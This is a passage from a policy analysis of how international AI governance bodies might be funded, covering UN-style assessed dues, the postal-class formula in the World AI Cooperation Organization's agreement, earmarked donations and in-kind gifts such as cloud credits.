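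Paying the experts would not solve this problem, because somebody has to test the models independently. National governments have spent far more on that than the UN has on its digital office. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million and focused on evaluating models. Its British counterpart had £100 million (about $132 million) and also worked on standards and research grants, according to Curl. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and allocated it another £240 million over the whole spending settlement, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. Even spread over ten years, that would give the institute nearly 20 times as much each year as the UN's digital office has.

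Other countries get some of the benefit. The institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and DSIT, the British department that runs the institute, describes it as an international reference point. A government in West Africa can test a model without writing its own software if it has trained staff and computing time. But British ministers decide what the institute works on. They have little reason to prioritize Haitian Creole, whereas an international institute with the same money might have members who insisted on it.

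International bodies do not always raise money more easily or reliably than national ones. The IPCC, the usual model for an AI panel, asked its members for larger voluntary contributions in July 2025. It has also cut staff travel and frozen a vacant junior post (IPCC, 2026). An AI panel funded in a similar way could run into the same trouble just as governments came to rely on its reports.

Several hundred million dollars a year could pay for an inspection body or a shared computing centre for academics, but not for a competitive frontier AI company. Training a single large model could use up the whole sum, and companies must also pay for staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve users. Curl reported in 2024 that technology giants were planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres. A hundred billion dollars would fund a joint research body at the top of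 his range for ten years, or the UN's digital office for about 62,000 years.

This is why Curl doubts that governments could match the private sector even by working together. He thinks giving researchers outside industry enough computing power to do good work is far more realistic. This smaller goal may also be more useful to countries without AI companies, since their researchers could use a shared computing centre without waiting for a rival to the leading models.

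### Problems that money cannot solve

Some functions on Curl's list would remain difficult with any budget. Extra money would not make forecasts of AI progress much more reliable, because that progress is inherently hard to predict. It also would not give a coordinating body authority that governments refuse to grant. Governments can set up their own institutes, choose how much to spend on them and share what they like. Curl notes that the network of these institutes lacks formal procedures for coordination, which makes it less useful to countries that do not already work together.

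Enforcement has a deeper political problem. Too many companies, laboratories and governments develop AI for an inspectorate to watch them all. It could concentrate on the roughly 40 companies that Curl counts as able to build the most capable models, or it could control the chips. But the supply chain for AI hardware depends heavily on American, Dutch and Japanese companies, so their governments can impose export controls on their own, as the United States did again in November 2026. An inspectorate with $500 million would still need those governments to give up some of that control.

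AI technology is hard to share because companies fear that outsiders will use access to their models to train competing ones, and governments worry about leaks of sensitive information. Few companies would sell model weights or training methods at a price an aid programme could afford. But companies already sell ordinary access to their models, and an international body with enough money could buy it for schools and clinics.

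Curl's distinction between lack of money and lack of political will is useful, but the two are hard to separate because the governments that must agree on a body's powers usually set its budget too. In 2024 the UN's members asked for a digital office, then gave it about $1.1 million less than the Secretary-General had requested for its first year. The difference was less than 0.03 per cent of the regular budget, though the advisory committee's worry about duplication was reasonable and the UN had little cash. The committee also opposed spending $24,500 to issue a single report, on how to finance AI capacity-building, in the UN's six official languages, and told the conference department to absorb the cost.

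## Compulsory membership contributions and the formulas that divide them

The UN's digital office gets its regular income from compulsory dues, and an AI body with a similar membership would probably want the same. A body funded by dues doesn't have to ask for donations every year, but its members first have to agree on how to divide the bill. Governments have mostly followed three principles. Under ability to pay, richer members owe more. Under benefit received, members owe more if they make greater use of what the body oversees, such as shipping or trade. Under free choice, the body publishes a list of contribution classes and each government picks one.

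The principle used to divide contributions can greatly change how much a country pays. The Marshall Islands pays the minimum share of the UN's regular budget but is one of the largest contributors to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), because many of the world's ships sail under its flag.

### How the UN measures ability to pay

The General Assembly adopts a new scale of assessments every three years, and the current one covers 2025 to 2027. The calculation starts with gross national income, which is everything a country's residents and companies earn, converted into dollars. The UN averages this income over three years and over six, applies the remaining steps to each average, and takes the midpoint of the two results. Averaging keeps one good year from sharply raising a country's bill, but it also means that a fast-growing economy pays for a while as if it were smaller than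 it is. China's share rose from about 15 per cent in the previous scale to 20 per cent in this one.

In the second step, countries below the World Bank's high-income line subtract 12.5 per cent of their foreign debt from their yearly income, on the assumption that they will repay the debt over eight years.

The third step reduces the bill for countries whose income per person is below the world average:

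assessable income = income after debt × (1 − 0.8 × gap)

The gap is how far the country's income per person falls short of the world average, as a fraction of that average. For a country with an income of $100 billion and foreign debt of $40 billion, the debt step removes $5 billion, leaving $95 billion. If its income per person is half the world average, the gap is 0.5 and the formula removes 40 per cent of that $95 billion. The UN then counts the country's income as $57 billion, and countries above the world average make up the difference.

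Finally, the UN applies the 0.001 per cent minimum, the 22 per cent ceiling and a maximum of 0.01 per cent for each of the least developed countries. The ceiling was 25 per cent until 2000. The UN lowered it in a political bargain, after the US Congress had made payment of $926 million in arrears conditional on a lower American share and other reforms.

The UN scale is generous to the poorest countries, but its 22 per cent ceiling also benefits the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies. The United States earns about a quarter of the world's income, so it already pays less than the formula would otherwise charge. The ceiling would matter a good deal for an AI body, because if AI made the country richer still, its share would stay at 22 per cent and other members would cover a growing difference.

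### Chosen units, ships and trade

The ITU lets each member government choose how many contribution units to pay for, at 318,000 Swiss francs per unit a year. The smallest class is one-sixteenth of a unit, or 19,875 francs, and is meant for the least developed countries. The United States has traditionally chosen 30 units, or 9.54 million francs, and has one vote, the same as a member in the smallest class.

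Each government in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) chooses its own contribution class and then owes the amount set for that class. This works better than expected, partly because governments care about their standing in an organisation that allocates radio frequencies. But a rich country can choose a low class, and nobody can raise its bill without its consent. Companies that join the ITU also pay dues, though they cannot vote. An AI body could copy this arrangement to collect money from developers without giving them formal control.

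At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), most of a member's bill depends on the tonnage of the ships on its register, and a smaller part on its ability to pay. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are therefore among the largest payers. They can afford this because shipowners pay them registration fees, so much of the cost ends up with the industry that the IMO regulates.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) divides its budget by each member's share of international trade, counting both imports and exports. Trading hubs such as Singapore and the Netherlands owe a much larger share of the WTO's budget than of the UN's. The minimum share is 0.015 per cent, 15 times the UN's, but on a budget of roughly 205 million Swiss francs that is only about 31,000 francs a year.

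### Should those who benefit more pay more?

Curl proposes that members who benefit more from an AI body should pay more towards it. Who pays more, and whether the split is fair, depends on which benefit the body measures.

Contributions could be based on how much each country gains from AI. A rule modelled on the IMO's could use computing capacity instead of tonnage. The United States has 67 per cent of identified AI data-centre capacity, so it would owe $67 million of a $100 million budget, about three times what it would owe under the UN scale. Most poor countries would owe almost nothing.

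A compute rule would also have to settle who pays the contribution for a data centre that a foreign company runs. The IMO charges the country where a ship is registered, wherever the owner lives. If an AI body did the same, it would charge Kenya for an American company's data centre near Nairobi. Kenya could recover the money by charging the operator, as Liberia does with shipowners, but only if the operator could not easily move to a country with lower fees.

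The body could instead base each member's contribution on what that member receives from it. A country that received $1 million worth of courses and computing time would then owe $1 million, which would defeat the purpose of a capacity-building programme. Even a milder version would charge the countries that most need help more than those that need none.

Curl's principle suits some functions better than others. If an inspectorate's approval helps developers sell abroad, countries with many developers could reasonably pay most of its cost. The same is true of joint research if only some members have laboratories that can use the results. Ability to pay makes much more sense as the basis for funding courses, connections and computing time in poor countries. One body could use both formulas, much as the IMO does, with dues based on income for its general work and a charge based on computing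 capacity for inspections.

The main difficulty is that the United States would have to agree. It insisted on a lower ceiling when the UN was charging it 25 per cent, so it would probably refuse to pay 67 per cent. If it stayed out, the compute rule would move most of the cost to China and other members with large data centres, and they might leave too.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

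The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the first large intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI, has adopted a contribution formula from the postal system. On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Another eight countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

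SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, counting Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Barbados or any G7 country.

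WAICO's stated purpose is close to the idea of AI benefit sharing. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes in an analysis of the agreement that the organisation covers only civilian AI. It is meant to help members build AI capacity, match countries that need AI with suppliers, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source development. At the launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

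A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson, taking fair geographical representation into account, and can create subsidiary bodies. Any state may apply for membership, subject to the Council's approval.

#### How many votes it takes

Under Article 7 of the agreement, the Council can decide only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. It first tries to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in a 29-member organisation, but it would need 14, because the quorum would be 20 members and two-thirds of 20 is 13.33.

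| Members of WAICO | Members needed for a meeting | Votes needed if only that many attend and all vote | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The three-member case matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single member could then pass a decision alone. By the same arithmetic, a decision would need two votes, although one might be enough if only two members attended, the other abstained, and the rules did not count abstentions as votes.

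His underlying concern is still a good one, especially about money. The Council adopts the financial regulations and sets the members' contributions. If the agreement took effect with three members, two of them could approve a formula before the other 35 founders had a vote. Those founders could later change it only with a two-thirds majority or by consensus, so a government that cares how much it pays has a reason to ratify early.

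#### What Article 9 allows

Article 9 gives WAICO several sources of income. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also consider members' level of economic development and capacity to pay. Governments, international organisations, companies and individuals can give money or other help if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. WAICO may also keep lawful revenue from cooperative projects, and he takes this to mean that it could sell services.

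Project revenue could conflict with WAICO's job of matching buyers and suppliers. If the organisation earned money when a ministry in Togo bought an AI system, it would have a reason to encourage the purchase even if a better system was available. Many of the suppliers would presumably be Chinese, since SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. The Council could reduce this risk by charging the same fee for advice however much a member buys.

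The UPU gives each contribution class a number of units. The price of a unit is the budget that members must cover divided by the total number of units. UPU members traditionally chose their own class, so the system resembles the ITU's more than the UN's. However, a WAICO member might not be free to choose again and could inherit the class its government had chosen for postal purposes.

Borrowed classes can also go out of date. The Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU) had a contribution system linked to a former version of the UPU's. In 2025 its officials needed a new basis and tested five variants, two of which met their criteria, according to APPU's *Development of a proposal for a new financial contributions system* (2025). The UPU has also amended its rules on contributions and classes, according to a protocol on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv. WAICO will have to decide whether its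 members' bills change whenever the postal classes do.

### Dividing $10 million among 37 members

Suppose WAICO has to raise $10 million a year from the 37 members on SESEC's list. In 2026 those countries have 133.1 postal units between them, so each unit costs about $75,000. China has 42 units, or 31.6 per cent of the total. Russia has 20, Brazil and South Africa have 10 each, and Ethiopia has half a unit.

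The alternative is to use the UN scale for 2025 to 2027. The 37 countries together pay about 26 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and China alone pays 20 per cent. In an organisation without the United States, Japan or the EU countries, China's share would therefore rise to about 77 per cent. The figures in the UN column are rounded and leave out the UN's ceilings and floor.

| Member | Bill with postal classes | Bill with UN scale | Effect of choosing postal classes |
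|---|---|---|---|
| China | $3.16 million | $7.7 million | Saves $4.5 million |
| Russia | $1.50 million | $0.8 million | Pays $0.7 million more |
| Brazil | $0.75 million | $0.54 million | Pays $0.2 million more |
| South Africa | $0.75 million | $0.1 million | Pays $0.65 million more |
| Ethiopia | $37,600 | $4,000 | Pays $34,000 more |
| Other 32 members together | $3.80 million | $0.9 million | Pay $2.9 million more |

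China pays less under the postal classes than it would under the UN scale, and the others as a group pay more to make up the difference. South Africa does especially badly. It owes the same as Brazil although its economy is much smaller, and its bill is more than seven times what it would be under the UN scale. Ethiopia's bill is more than nine times what it would be under the UN scale, but the amount is small.

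This is only an illustration. It assumes a total of $10 million, and the Council may adjust the bills for members' development level and capacity to pay. A large enough adjustment would bring the bills close to the figures in the UN column.

Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model. They may have wanted to save China money, though $4.5 million is trivial for the Chinese government. They may also have worried that an organisation with three-quarters of its dues from one country would look like an arm of that country's foreign ministry. With postal classes, China would still pay by far the most, but other members would provide two-thirds of the money and could more plausibly call the organisation their own.

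Copying the UN's 22 per cent ceiling would be a poor way to limit China's share. China and Russia would each pay $2.2 million, and the remaining $5.6 million would fall on 35 much smaller contributors. Brazil would pay around $2 million, well over twice its contribution under postal classes. The ceiling works tolerably at the UN because several other rich countries can absorb the difference, but none of those countries belongs to WAICO.

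#### What the dues would pay for

Whether a member gains more than it contributes also depends on how much of the money goes to programmes. At the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the share may be less than half. The UPU's *Programme and Budget 2026* (2025) sets out total spending of 87.9 million Swiss francs, with 39.5 million from the regular budget, 31.5 million from voluntary funding and 16.8 million from sales of products and services. About 56 per cent of the regular budget goes on support functions such as management, finance and computer systems. The union's work to develop postal services through cooperation relies mostly on voluntary funding, which supplies 17.8 million francs, compared with 7.0 million from the regular budget.

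If WAICO spent its dues in the same proportions, it would have $4.4 million left for programmes, or about $119,000 for each of the 37 members if shared equally. Under the postal classes, Ethiopia would get back roughly three times what it paid, while South Africa would get back less than a sixth of what it paid. The 32 members in the table's last row would pay an average of $119,000 each, so as a group they would roughly break even. Under the UN scale, they would get back about four times what they paid.

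No real organisation would share its programmes so evenly, and support staff also do useful work. But the calculation suggests that WAICO's dues alone would transfer very little to most of its members. China's separate promises could easily matter more. Xi Jinping has pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If they all went to WAICO's other 37 founders, each would get an average of about 27 places a year, but China could still choose the recipients.

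### When members do not pay

No international body can seize a government's money, so its power to enforce compulsory dues is limited. The UN's main penalty, under Article 19 of its Charter, is to take away a member's vote in the General Assembly when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the member failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

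Countries that are willing to pay can still lose their vote. Iran lost its vote in January 2022 because American sanctions made it hard to transfer the money, and regained it after South Korea paid about $18 million from frozen Iranian funds. Larger debtors can avoid this by paying just enough each year to stay under the arrears limit, and a permanent member of the Security Council would keep its veto there even if it lost its vote in the General Assembly.

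The UN's recent cash crisis shows how much damage one large debtor can do. The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025. By the end of that year, members owed a record $1.57 billion, more than twice the amount owed a year earlier. Since the UN cannot easily borrow to fill the gap, it has to spend less than the budget its members approved. A UN rule makes the shortage worse by requiring it to credit unspent money back to members, even when the money went unspent because their dues never arrived.

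The cuts have spread well beyond administration. The General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by about 7 per cent from its 2025 level and abolished roughly 2,900 posts. The UN human rights office had about $90 million less than it needed in 2025 and lost around 300 jobs. In October 2025, UN officials planned to withdraw about a quarter of the peacekeepers in nine missions, which members fund through a separate compulsory scale.

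The United States has also left or is leaving several organisations. In January 2026 it withdrew from the World Health Organization, which had been trying to rely more on dues, with about $260 million unpaid. Its withdrawal from UNESCO, which helps run the UN's working group on AI, takes effect at the end of December 2026. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 other organisations and UN bodies, including the IPCC and UNCTAD. Leaving UNCTAD does not reduce what the United States owes, because UNCTAD's core money comes from the UN's regular budget, and members cannot opt out of parts of that budget, although they can refuse to pay.

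Article 17 of WAICO's agreement is meant to prevent sudden departures. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving and still owes any unpaid contributions. The American exit from the World Health Organization suggests that such debts are hard to collect once a country has left.

WAICO would be most vulnerable if China stopped paying, and the postal classes would protect poorer members from this better than the UN scale. In the $10 million example, the organisation would lose about a third of its dues under the postal classes, whereas under the UN scale it would lose more than three-quarters and probably have to close most of its programmes. That protection may be worth $34,000 a year to Ethiopia, but South Africa would pay $650,000 for it and has a much stronger case for asking the Council to adjust its bill.

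## Voluntary, earmarked and in-kind contributions

Dues rarely cover everything members want an international body to do, so most bodies also seek donations, which can multiply a small budget. But donors usually restrict what their money may buy, and a body that relies on restricted gifts can end up doing quite different work from what its members agreed. AI complicates this because many donations will probably be computing time, model access or training instead of cash.

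### How a restriction moves spending

Suppose the members of an AI body approve a $50 million plan. It assigns $10 million each to computing time, courses for officials, tests of AI models in neglected languages, a yearly report on risks, and advice on drafting AI laws. Dues bring in $10 million. One donor then offers $15 million for computing time, another offers $10 million for courses, and nobody offers anything for the other three.

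Managers hire people to run the computing programme, which now has 50 per cent more money than the members wanted, and write new proposals that these two donors might like. The earmarked projects also need accountants, offices and progress reports. If this overhead comes to 12 per cent of the projects' value and the donors allow only 7 per cent, the body must pay the other $1.25 million from its dues. That leaves $8.75 million for three programmes to which the members had assigned $30 million. The language tests, which the members voted for, may lapse without a vote to drop them.

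Ihl, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Core and Earmarked Funding in Multilateral Development Cooperation*, reviewed 36 studies published between 2005 and 2024. In several of them, staff described using core funding to administer earmarked projects because donors paid too little for overhead. Some organisations keep their overhead charges low to attract donors, which makes the shortfall worse. One of the studies followed 15 UN agencies from 2002 to 2015 and found that earmarked money let them hire more people, but that agencies relying more on it had a smaller share of staff on permanent contracts.

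Short employment contracts may also make an organisation less careful about which gifts it accepts. Law professor Kristina Daugirdas argues in *Funding Global Governance* (2021) that temporary employees have less reason to worry about a donation whose harm will appear only years later.

### How the UN came to depend on earmarks

*How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) traces donors' control over most UN development spending to a series of small steps rather than a single decision by members. Members first chose to expand technical assistance with voluntary contributions, which no government was obliged to make. The rules still banned earmarks, so donors could decide how much to give but not what the money was spent on.

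In the 1960s, the Netherlands and Sweden offered the UN money earmarked for particular purposes, and the UN began to change its rules to accept it. Both countries meant to add to their unrestricted contributions and help the UN do more. Some 40 years later, earmarked money had become dominant, and donors were using the same rules to replace unrestricted contributions and constrain the UN's work.

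Governments that would have fought an open proposal to give donors control had little reason to oppose a friendly offer from Sweden. Graham argues that, as a result, both admirers and critics of the UN misjudge who has influence there. Poor countries have the same vote as rich ones, but it gives them little influence when the bodies they vote in do not allocate the money.

Reversing the change has proved difficult. In the 2018 Funding Compact, UN members promised more flexible money in return for greater openness and efficiency. They have since set a target of making 30 per cent of their voluntary contributions to UN development work unrestricted by 2027. The share was 11.8 per cent in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2024, according to UNDP (2025). Over the same period, the number of governments that individually met the 30 per cent mark fell from 47 to 41, against a target of 100.

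A new AI body could avoid this problem more easily than the UN can undo it, because it can set rules before any programme depends on a particular donor. WAICO requires its Council's approval for outside donations, which is a start, but the Council could still approve a series of donations that each look harmless and together make WAICO dependent on a donor.

### What earmarking does to aid

Donors often say they earmark funds to help countries that their own aid programmes cannot reach. Eichenauer and Reinsberg (2017) tested this in *What determines earmarked funding to international development organizations*, using data on more than 100,000 earmarked projects that 23 rich countries funded through 290 multilateral institutions between 1990 and 2012. For each donor, they compared the amounts that went to up to 158 recipient countries, excluding humanitarian aid and debt relief.

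Donors mostly used earmarked aid where they were already active. They gave more than eight times as much of it to countries where they had their own aid programmes, after adjusting for factors such as income and population. Countries that had been at war in the previous five years received about 43 per cent more. Donors with market-oriented economies, such as the United States and Britain, also gave about 43 per cent more to countries whose quality of government was one standard deviation lower, apparently to bypass those countries' ministries. Natural disasters made no clear difference. Eichenauer and Reinsberg caution that their method cannot establish causes, and a donor may find it easier to choose good projects in a country it knows. But if donors to AI governance bodies behave similarly, a country without existing ties to them will depend heavily on core funding.

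Earmarked money can still favour poor countries. Eichenauer and Knack (2018), in *Poverty and Policy Selectivity of World Bank Trust Funds*, studied the accounts in which the World Bank holds donors' earmarked contributions. Overall, these trust funds favoured poorer countries and countries with better policies, although types of fund differed. In the 2016 version of the study, Eichenauer and Knack concluded that the funds did not undermine the criteria of the International Development Association, the part of the Bank that lends cheaply to poor countries. They also found signs that donors' strategic interests influenced the allocation, especially in the funds that donors controlled most closely. A cloud company that hands out its own credits would have even more control, so contributions to AI bodies may favour poorer countries less than these trust funds did.

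Earmarked projects also seem to work somewhat less well. *Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2024) examined up to 3,590 UNDP projects in 128 countries between 2004 and 2020. Projects with a larger share of core funding had less money overall but achieved more of their objectives. Their regions also scored higher on human development, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Part of the difference could be because donors earmark harder projects.

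*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) analyses 7,571 projects that five organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. At the World Bank, supervising an earmarked project cost about 1.5 times as much as supervising a comparable core-funded one. The Bank's evaluators also rate the Bank's own work on each project from 1 to 6, and earmarked projects scored only 0.06 lower on average. Earmarked projects scored lower by a statistically significant margin at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. Earmarking had no clear effect on ratings of what the projects achieved.

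Ihl and colleagues describe earmarked projects as 1.5 times more expensive, but that figure covers only supervision costs. If supervision normally takes 4 per cent of a project's budget, earmarking would raise it to 6 per cent, so the project would lose 2 per cent of its value, rather than the third it would lose if all its costs rose by half. Their review also includes a World Bank study with a bigger difference in results. Projects with core funding raised local economic activity by 3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for projects funded by trust funds.

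Overall, the evidence favours core funding, but only six of the 36 studies measured whether projects achieved their aims. Ihl and colleagues know of no study that compares earmarked projects with those donors run themselves. That comparison matters because a donor that cannot earmark may keep the money in its own aid programme.

### Why accept restricted money?

Governments have to justify their aid to parliaments and auditors. A contribution to an organisation's general budget is hard to defend, whereas an earmarked one lets a minister point to a particular clinic or course. World Bank trust funds come with accounting rules and indicators that show donors what their money achieved. Personal experience can also draw support to a particular programme. Daugirdas cites a news report that traced US Senator Mitch McConnell's support for the WHO's polio programmes to his childhood experience of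 the disease.

According to Ihl and colleagues, rich countries' earmarked aid rose from $19 billion in 2013 to $48 billion in 2022, after adjusting for inflation, while their core aid rose from $40 billion to $51 billion. The 2023 study by Heinzel and colleagues concludes that earmarked funds have mainly added to core funding, while Graham describes donors using them as a substitute for it. Both could be right, because nobody knows how much core funding would have grown if donors had been unable to earmark. Graham expects a shift back to core funding to leave the UN with less money overall.

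Earmarked contributions can improve an organisation's choices. They have led some bodies to take up neglected subjects within their mandates, such as climate change. One author in the review by Ihl and colleagues found that earmarking worked better when an organisation divided its tasks clearly, for example by using core funding for standards and earmarked funding for projects in particular countries.

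Foundations can also act before governments agree. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) propose that foundations start an international AI body to bring governments and experts together and develop good practice. They estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third is roughly $17 million a year, or ten times the UN digital office's regular budget. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that would be a natural funder of such a body, and the Omidyar Network Fund already supports the UN's AI panel.

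In the $50 million example, the two donors raise the body's income from $10 million to $35 million. Even after the body loses $1.25 million to overhead, officials in poor countries get courses that could not have been paid for from dues. Refusing the money to defend multilateral principles would serve these officials badly. The tests, the risk report and the legal advice suffer, so the body should protect those programmes first.

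### The World Health Organization

The WHO is an extreme case of dependence on donors. *Financing the World Health Organization* (Daugirdas and Burci, 2019) reported that voluntary contributions, mostly earmarked, made up more than 80 per cent of its funds at the time. Companies, foundations and other non-state donors supplied almost half of its money, and the Gates Foundation gave more than any government except the United States. In 2016 and 2017, only 4 per cent of voluntary contributions came without restrictions. At those proportions, the WHO could allocate less than a quarter of its money freely.

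The WHO's members have tried to regain control of its budget. Before 2013, the World Health Assembly, in which every member has a vote, approved only the part funded by dues. It now approves the whole budget and limits what the WHO may collect for each broad category of work. These limits can stop a popular programme from growing too large, but they can't make anyone fund an unpopular one. The Assembly has, however, given the director-general more freedom to spend dues on programmes that donors neglect.

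Reliance on donors may also discourage criticism. In 2003, the WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, criticized China for its secrecy about SARS, but she was in the last months of her term. Two years later, members adopted new health regulations and required her successors to report on how well countries followed them. Daugirdas notes that these reports have not named the countries that fell short, and suggests that the need for donations may be partly why. Curl mentions a similar suspicion that the WHO delayed declaring an emergency over Covid-19 for fear of losing China's contributions. Neither case is strong evidence that money discouraged criticism, because the WHO also needs governments to share information and admit its experts.

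In 2016, Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN humanitarian and counterterrorism programmes after the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among forces that had gravely harmed children. Ban Ki-moon, then secretary-general, removed the coalition from the list and admitted he had feared for the millions of children who relied on other UN programmes. An AI body that publishes unfavourable test results could face the same choice if the offended government also pays for its courses in poor countries.

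Donors can also leave. In January 2025, the United States announced that it would quit the WHO and stopped all payments. This left a gap of about $600 million in that year's budget, according to *World Health Assembly Adopts “Pandemic Accord”; China Pledges $500 Million to WHO* (Yang, 2025). The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and cut about half of its leadership team. Donald Trump's government acted on an unusual scale, but *Beyond Trump* (The Global Observatory, 2026) traces the use of voluntary funding as a political tool to earlier far-right governments.

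Members responded in May 2025 by raising their dues by 20 per cent. Dues had supplied less than a quarter of the WHO's income, so the increase would bring in at most 5 per cent of its previous income, while its budget was cut by about 21 per cent. China also pledged $500 million over five years. Even if all of it is additional to China's dues, $100 million a year replaces less than a fifth of the $550 million a year the WHO cut from its plans. The pledge also gives the WHO a new large donor that it will not want to offend.

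Curl proposes that an AI body should be able to carry out its core functions without voluntary contributions. He would accept donations for less essential work, such as one-off reports. The body in the example could come close to this by spending its $10 million of dues on the tests, the risk report and legal advice, and leaving computing time and courses to donors. Poor countries would then bear most of the risk of a donor leaving, since they are the main users of the donated programmes. A reserve large enough to finish courses already under way would reduce that risk at modest cost.

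### Gifts of computing time, models and training

In-kind contributions are likely to matter more for AI than for most fields because a few companies control the most valuable inputs. A cloud company with idle chips might offer credits with a list price of $10 million that cost it only $3 million in electricity and staff. Recipients could get far more computing this way than they could buy with the cash the company would otherwise have given. But a report that counts the credits at list price would value the contribution at more than three times what the company spent. The company may also withdraw the offer once paying customers want the chips.

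In-kind gifts differ in what remains after they end. When cloud credits or access to a commercial model run out, recipients keep only what they made with them. Donated chips stay in the country, but they need electricity, repairs and software, and will be out of date within a few years. Training lasts longest if the trainees stay. A model that anyone can download falls somewhere in between, because the supplier cannot take back a copy but may stop publishing improvements.

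Governments compete too. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications from American companies. Recipients generally have to pay, but a subsidised loan has some of the effects of a gift. A complete package suits a ministry with few engineers, but its parts are harder to replace individually.

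China's offers focus more on training, including the 5,000 places Xi Jinping has promised to developing countries. Engineers who learn on Chinese models may later choose Chinese suppliers, but they could apply most of their skills elsewhere. Chinese companies also publish downloadable models such as Kimi.

#### When a free allocation ties a country to one supplier

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a health ministry three free years of computing services that it needs and that cost $2 million a year on the open market. The ministry builds its patient records around the company's tools, its staff learn to use them, and clinics come to rely on them every day. By the end of the third year, moving to a rival would cost $4 million in new software, retraining and data transfer.

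The company can now charge more than its rivals. If the ministry plans to use the service for another four years, the company could ask for almost $3 million a year before switching became worthwhile. The ministry would overpay by up to $4 million in total, the cost of switching. But it saved $6 million during the free period, so it is still at least $2 million better off.

| Gift | Saved during the free period | Most the ministry could later overpay | Net result |
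|---|---|---|---|
| Three years free, costly to leave | $6 million | $4 million | Gains at least $2 million |
| One year free, costly to leave | $2 million | $4 million | Could lose $2 million |
| One year free, easy to leave | $2 million | $0.5 million | Gains at least $1.5 million |

A free year is therefore worth accepting if the ministry can leave cheaply, but may not be otherwise. Negotiators should care at least as much about the right to export data in a standard format as about the size of the gift. The savings count only if the ministry uses the service and would otherwise have paid for it. A ministry that would have bought nothing should judge the gift by what the service is worth to its patients, which could be much more or much less than $2 million a year.

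Losing the service is a greater danger than higher prices. Sanctions, a change in export rules or a company's own decision could end it overnight. If this had a 10 per cent chance of happening over the period and would cost $20 million, the expected loss would be $2 million, enough to cancel the gain in the first row. Paper records and a tested backup system could reduce the damage, but a poor ministry may struggle to pay for them.

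Some uses carry almost none of these risks. A university could use a year of free credits to build a Wolof speech dataset and keep the dataset after the credits ran out. A weather agency could try several models before buying any. Free access seems most dangerous where a service has to run every day for years and nobody has budgeted for the year after the free access ends.

An international body could get countries better terms on credits by collecting offers from several suppliers and letting countries choose. It could also accept credits only if they include the right to export data and a year's notice before the service ends. Few small governments could obtain such terms alone. But if the body accepts credits from only one company, it will make many countries dependent on that company at once.

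Gifts from companies pose a different problem when the body also sets standards or tests models. The WHO's rules bar it from accepting money or in-kind contributions from private companies for its standard-setting work. An AI body could adopt the same rule for computing time and seconded staff, but not for access to unreleased models, which only their developers can provide. Governments could legally require developers to give testers that access, so that the testers would not owe the developers a favour.

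### What the safeguards would cost

Curl recommends three rules for earmarked contributions, taken from Daugirdas. A body could require a minimum number of donors for each project, limit the share any one donor provides, and define in advance which restrictions it will accept. Daugirdas was more tentative than Curl suggests. She offered these as options and thought it too early to propose specific rules, because outsiders know so little about how organisations currently handle donations.

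The drawbacks of each rule depend on how donors respond. For example, a computing programme for African universities might have three donors, who offer $20 million, $6 million and $4 million.

A rule requiring at least three donors would not reduce this programme's funding. But without the two smaller donors, the programme would have had to refuse the whole $20 million. A large donor could also get around the rule by persuading two allies to give $1,000 each, so the rule would need to set a minimum contribution as well.

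Limiting each donor to half the programme's budget would cost more. The largest donor could give only as much as the other two together, so the programme would accept $10 million of that donor's $20 million and shrink from $30 million to $20 million. But every extra dollar from a smaller donor would let the largest donor give another dollar, which might encourage both to give more. The body could also invite the largest donor to give the other $10 million as core funding. It would lose no money if the donor agreed, though the evidence from the Funding Compact suggests that many donors would not.

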